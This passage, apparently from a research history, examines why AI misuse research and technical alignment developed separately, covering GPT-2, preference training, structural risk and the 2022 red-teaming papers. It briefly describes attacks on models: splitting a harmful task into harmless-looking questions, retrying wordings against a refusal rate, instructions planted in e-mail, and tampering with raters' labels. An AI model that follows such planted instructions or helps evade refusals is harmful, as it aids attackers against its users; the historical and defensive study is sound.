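Publishing habits also suggest this separation. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 97.1% appeared at conferences on machine learning and language processing. About 1% studied people, and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems. A project based on watching spammers or interviewing moderators would have looked out of place. But the count includes only certain venues, and it covers a later period than most of the work discussed here.

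Some funding came with conditions that excluded misuse. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on what a pool of funding was for, Christiano wanted research on threats to humanity's future from irreversible *unintended* effects of AI. The note excluded short-term problems and cases where AI interacts with another technology that itself threatens humanity. Research on AI that could help a terrorist design a virus would not have qualified, because the harm would be intended and would involve biotechnology.

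One funding note is too little evidence to establish what funders in general wanted. At least some people who worked for funders took misuse seriously. The 2018 report on malicious use lists Helen Toner fourth among its 26 authors, and at the time she worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that paid for a good deal of alignment research.

The GPT-2 comparison is stronger evidence against this explanation, because OpenAI employed both groups and they still asked different questions. Separate employers may have widened the gap between misuse work and technical alignment.

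### Models that could not refuse

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the obvious way to combine misuse work with technical alignment, but it was hardly an option in 2019. GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. Given the first line of a phishing e-mail, it would write something like the second line, and it had no particular tendency to treat the first as a request from someone who might intend harm.

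The mathematics of preference training shows why this matters. Ziegler and colleagues give the best result their method could reach with a given reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refusal scores two points more than a helpful reply to a scammer and that β is 0.2. Perfect training would multiply the odds of a refusal by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that had refused once in 1,000 attempts would then refuse about 96% of the time, but one that had written a coherent refusal once in a billion attempts would still refuse only about once in 45,000.

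Preference training strengthens behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, so it is hard to use on a model that never refuses requests. Developers can get around this by first giving the model written refusals to imitate, but the model also has to recognise which requests are harmful. Christiano had made the related point that it becomes hard to talk about alignment at all when an AI has very little ability.

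Users could also have fine-tuned any refusals away, because OpenAI was publishing GPT-2's weights and did not yet offer hosted access.

If weak models kept misuse work and technical alignment apart, the two should have begun to join once models could follow instructions and companies hosted them, and by 2022 they had. The other explanations don't predict this. The timing is good evidence but not conclusive, because companies also had paying customers by then, and a chatbot that insulted people or helped criminals had become a commercial problem.

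The weakness of early models explains why nobody trained GPT-2 to refuse, but not why alignment researchers showed little interest in detecting synthetic text or in deciding who should have access to a model. Neither task required a model that could follow instructions.

### Priorities and reputation

Alignment researchers may simply have thought misuse was less important, or that enough other people were already working on it. A common rule of thumb compares the good that one more researcher could do in each field:

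value of one more researcher ≈ importance of the problem / number of people already working on it

The rule assumes that each doubling of the workforce brings the same gain. If 100 people worked on alignment and 10,000 on computer security, misuse would have to be 100 times as important as alignment for a newcomer to do as much good working on it. With these invented figures, a researcher could care a great deal about fraud and still reasonably choose alignment.

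The conclusion depends on how many of the 10,000 security specialists were thinking about AI. If only 100 were, the advantage of alignment disappears. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* supports the smaller count, because it observed that nobody had yet analysed AI and malicious intent comprehensively. The argument that misuse already had enough attention was therefore weak in early 2018, though it may have been sound for ordinary cybercrime.

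Few alignment researchers seem to have written down a comparison of this kind. Christiano comes closest in his funding note, but he states a preference without giving his reasoning. This explanation is plausible because many people in the field did choose their work by such comparisons, but that is an inference about their motives.

Fear for the field's reputation is better documented. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* records a worry raised at the Oxford workshop that researchers would avoid the subject for fear of a tarnished reputation and "reduced funding or premature regulation".

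The passage reports what people at a workshop said about researchers in general. It gives no names and no estimate of how many felt this way, and a researcher who had stayed away for this reason would probably not have attended. The fear also fits alignment researchers rather poorly, because they were already telling the public that advanced AI might be catastrophic, which did little to protect the field's image. Concern about reputation may better explain why ordinary machine-learning researchers stayed silent than why alignment researchers, who had already accepted an unpopular subject, stayed away from misuse work.

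Differences in method and the limits of early models best explain why misuse work stayed apart from technical alignment. The definitions reflected an existing division and probably helped to preserve it.

### People and papers on both sides

The separation was never complete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set the agenda for work on accidents, had six authors. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, also helped write the 2018 report on malicious use. Amodei was also one of the eight people who wrote Ziegler's paper. The 2018 report lists its authors in order of contribution, with Steinhardt fourteenth and Amodei last, so their part in it may have been small, but they were willing to put their names to it.

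That report's call for red teaming also anticipated how the fields would later connect, because it covered both "security vulnerabilities and safety issues".

Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had both worked on the 2016 paper, joined another attempt at a common agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It put several problems related to misuse on the same list as alignment, including resistance to attackers and the use of machine learning in computer defence. The 2016 paper had mentioned misuse only as a neighbouring subject.

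The intended readers may have affected that choice. Hendrycks later explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of threats to humanity's survival. Hackers and adversarial inputs were easier to discuss with them. Concern about the field's image seems to have brought security into the agenda, the opposite of what the Oxford participants had feared.

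A survey by Kirchner and colleagues also shows a partial division within the alignment literature. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises the survey, which sorted the literature into five clusters. It counted AI governance as part of that literature, but in a separate cluster from current language models, where it placed the work on adversarial training.

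### What the studies of co-authorship measure

The largest studies of divisions in this area compare AI safety with AI ethics, the field concerned with fairness, accountability and present harms to society. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used "pure" for authors who wrote only about safety or only about ethics, and counted how often people worked with others in their own field.

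Safety and ethics researchers collaborated within their own field 83.1% of the time. For each collaboration between the two fields, there were about 2.8 between safety researchers and 2.1 between ethics researchers. Similar numbers of people published only in safety and only in ethics, so random pairing would have put only about half of their collaborations within a field. A few people made most of the connections between the fields, with 5% of papers supplying more than 85% of them.

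Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what 3,555 papers said about the other field. They had a language model rate each paper and checked a sample of the ratings by hand. They found that 95.4% of the papers did not engage seriously with the other field, and most never mentioned it.

Neither figure measures the distance between misuse and alignment, because both studies count much of the research on attacks and misuse as safety, along with alignment. Somebody could measure the older division by counting how many people cited both the 2018 report on malicious use and Ziegler's paper, and comparing that number with the overlap expected by chance. Toner and Acharya's clusters are the nearest substitute, but they cover attacks on AI better than crimes committed with it.

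The 2016 agenda mentioned misuse near the end of the paper, but these studies show that more work on it is now labelled as safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that malicious use is a growing concern in both safety and ethics, and that misuse is now the main reason safety researchers study downloadable models. *Whose Safety?* found that red teaming made up 19.3% of safety papers, while alignment training, which trains models to do what people want, made up 18.2%. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which mapped the vocabulary of peer-reviewed safety research, also found growing recognition of cybersecurity.

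### Harms that are neither accident nor misuse

Three days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Zwetsloot and Dafoe published an article objecting to the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. The article was about harms that arise between parties with no malicious intent, which Dafoe and his co-authors had deliberately excluded from the 2018 report.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the categories of misuse and accidents both direct attention to the last step before a harm, when a person abuses a technology or a system malfunctions, although earlier steps may matter more. They compared the problem to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

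One of their examples was a fatal crash in early 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had turned off its emergency braking. The engineers feared that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

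AI can also change the situation in which other people make decisions. A country can deter a nuclear attack only if some of its weapons would survive to retaliate. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a frightened government might start a war by striking first in a crisis, even if nothing had malfunctioned and no criminal or AI weapon was involved.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called these causes "structural" and wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and security specialists. They also thought many remedies would have to be collective, such as regulation or agreements between countries, because changing one person's behaviour would do little to reduce the danger.

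Google gave free computing time to people copying GPT-2, which fits their argument well. Neither Google nor the people it helped intended harm, and no system failed, yet together they shortened the delay that OpenAI was trying to create. Neither a threat model for spammers nor a better reward model would have addressed this.

The idea's weakness is its breadth, since almost every harm has a structural cause if one looks back far enough. Even ordinary fraud depends on how banks and telephone companies do business. The categories also overlap. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the post to mean that a catastrophe might well come from negligence, which is neither deliberate nor quite an accident. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural"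 suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. The term might therefore help a negligent company avoid blame.

### Attacking models in order to train them

Misuse and alignment became connected in practice through the method that Ziegler and colleagues had tried on GPT-2. They had asked workers to prefer cheerful text, but a developer could use the same method and ask workers to prefer refusals.

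In early 2022 OpenAI used a more developed form of the method to make GPT-3 better at following instructions. That spring, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described training an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, using a reward model trained on two kinds of conversation. In one, workers asked the assistant for help and chose the more useful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke it into saying something harmful and marked which reply was worse.

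Being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, because an assistant can avoid nearly all harm by refusing nearly everything. The developer has to decide how many cooks' questions about knives the assistant should refuse in order to stop one person planning a stabbing.

Two other papers from 2022 turned red teaming into machine-learning research. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another, and a classifier to pick out offensive replies. This method could try far more questions than people could, but it found only the kinds of failure that the classifier recognised. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid people to attack models of several sizes, and published the attacks for others to study. Models trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds did not clearly improve with size.

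The Anthropic paper's author list shows how the fields had joined. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell had worked on OpenAI's report about the release of GPT-2, and Amodei and Tom Brown had worked on training GPT-2 with human preferences. In 2022 all four co-wrote the Anthropic study, which drew lessons for training the model from attacks on it.

The new work still covered only part of misuse. The paid attackers were mostly ordinary people typing into a chat window, like the least skilled of the three groups OpenAI had described in 2019. They were good at finding insults and bad advice. But a professional criminal could split a task into questions that each looked harmless, so there would be no reason to refuse any one of them.

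### Costs and benefits of two fields

Separation had some advantages. A narrow definition of alignment let researchers make progress on reward learning without first settling who should have access to a model, and the policy staff could study propagandists without waiting for a theory of human values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see similar benefits in the split between safety and ethics, where researchers who ignore the other side can avoid divisive arguments and concentrate on concrete goals. They also warn that separate groups tend to rediscover each other's ideas and can neglect problems that involve both fields.

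Reward learning was a problem of this kind, because a method that makes a model follow people's wishes more closely also makes it more useful to people who want to do harm. Someone who combined the two GPT-2 projects in 2019 might have asked what a propagandist could do with 5,000 comparisons that favored angry text.

Later writers have tried to describe the border more carefully. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, published in 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that the two fields had developed with different aims and different assumptions about who or what causes harm, and that managing AI risk needs both. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) complained that people often use the two terms interchangeably. They defined each term separately but stressed that a security breach can cause a safety failure, and vice versa. For example, an intruder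 who altered the workers' ratings could give a model bad goals without touching the model. Conversely, an assistant that obeys any instruction it finds in an e-mail gives an attacker a way in.

The difference in assumptions affects how a developer should read a test result. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests. For accidents, that may be a good score, since an ordinary user will rarely meet the remaining 0.1%. An attacker can keep trying. If each new wording has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts works is

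1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure, and a hosted service may close the attacker's account long before the thousandth try. Still, a researcher who reports only the average would miss the problem that a security specialist would look for first.

Separation probably did little harm while GPT-2 was the best model available, because a joint team could have done little about refusals. The harm grew once models could follow instructions. Developers had known since at least 2018 that red teaming might expose both kinds of failure, but the main papers connecting red teaming to preference training appeared only in 2022. Some of that delay was unavoidable, since an attack on a model is most useful to people who know how to train the weakness away.

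The habits of the two fields have still not fully merged. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a small pilot study of whether alignment papers test for the worst case. All the papers on red teaming and robustness did, which is unsurprising because they study attacks, but none of the papers on training with human feedback did. A full study of at least 30 papers is under way.
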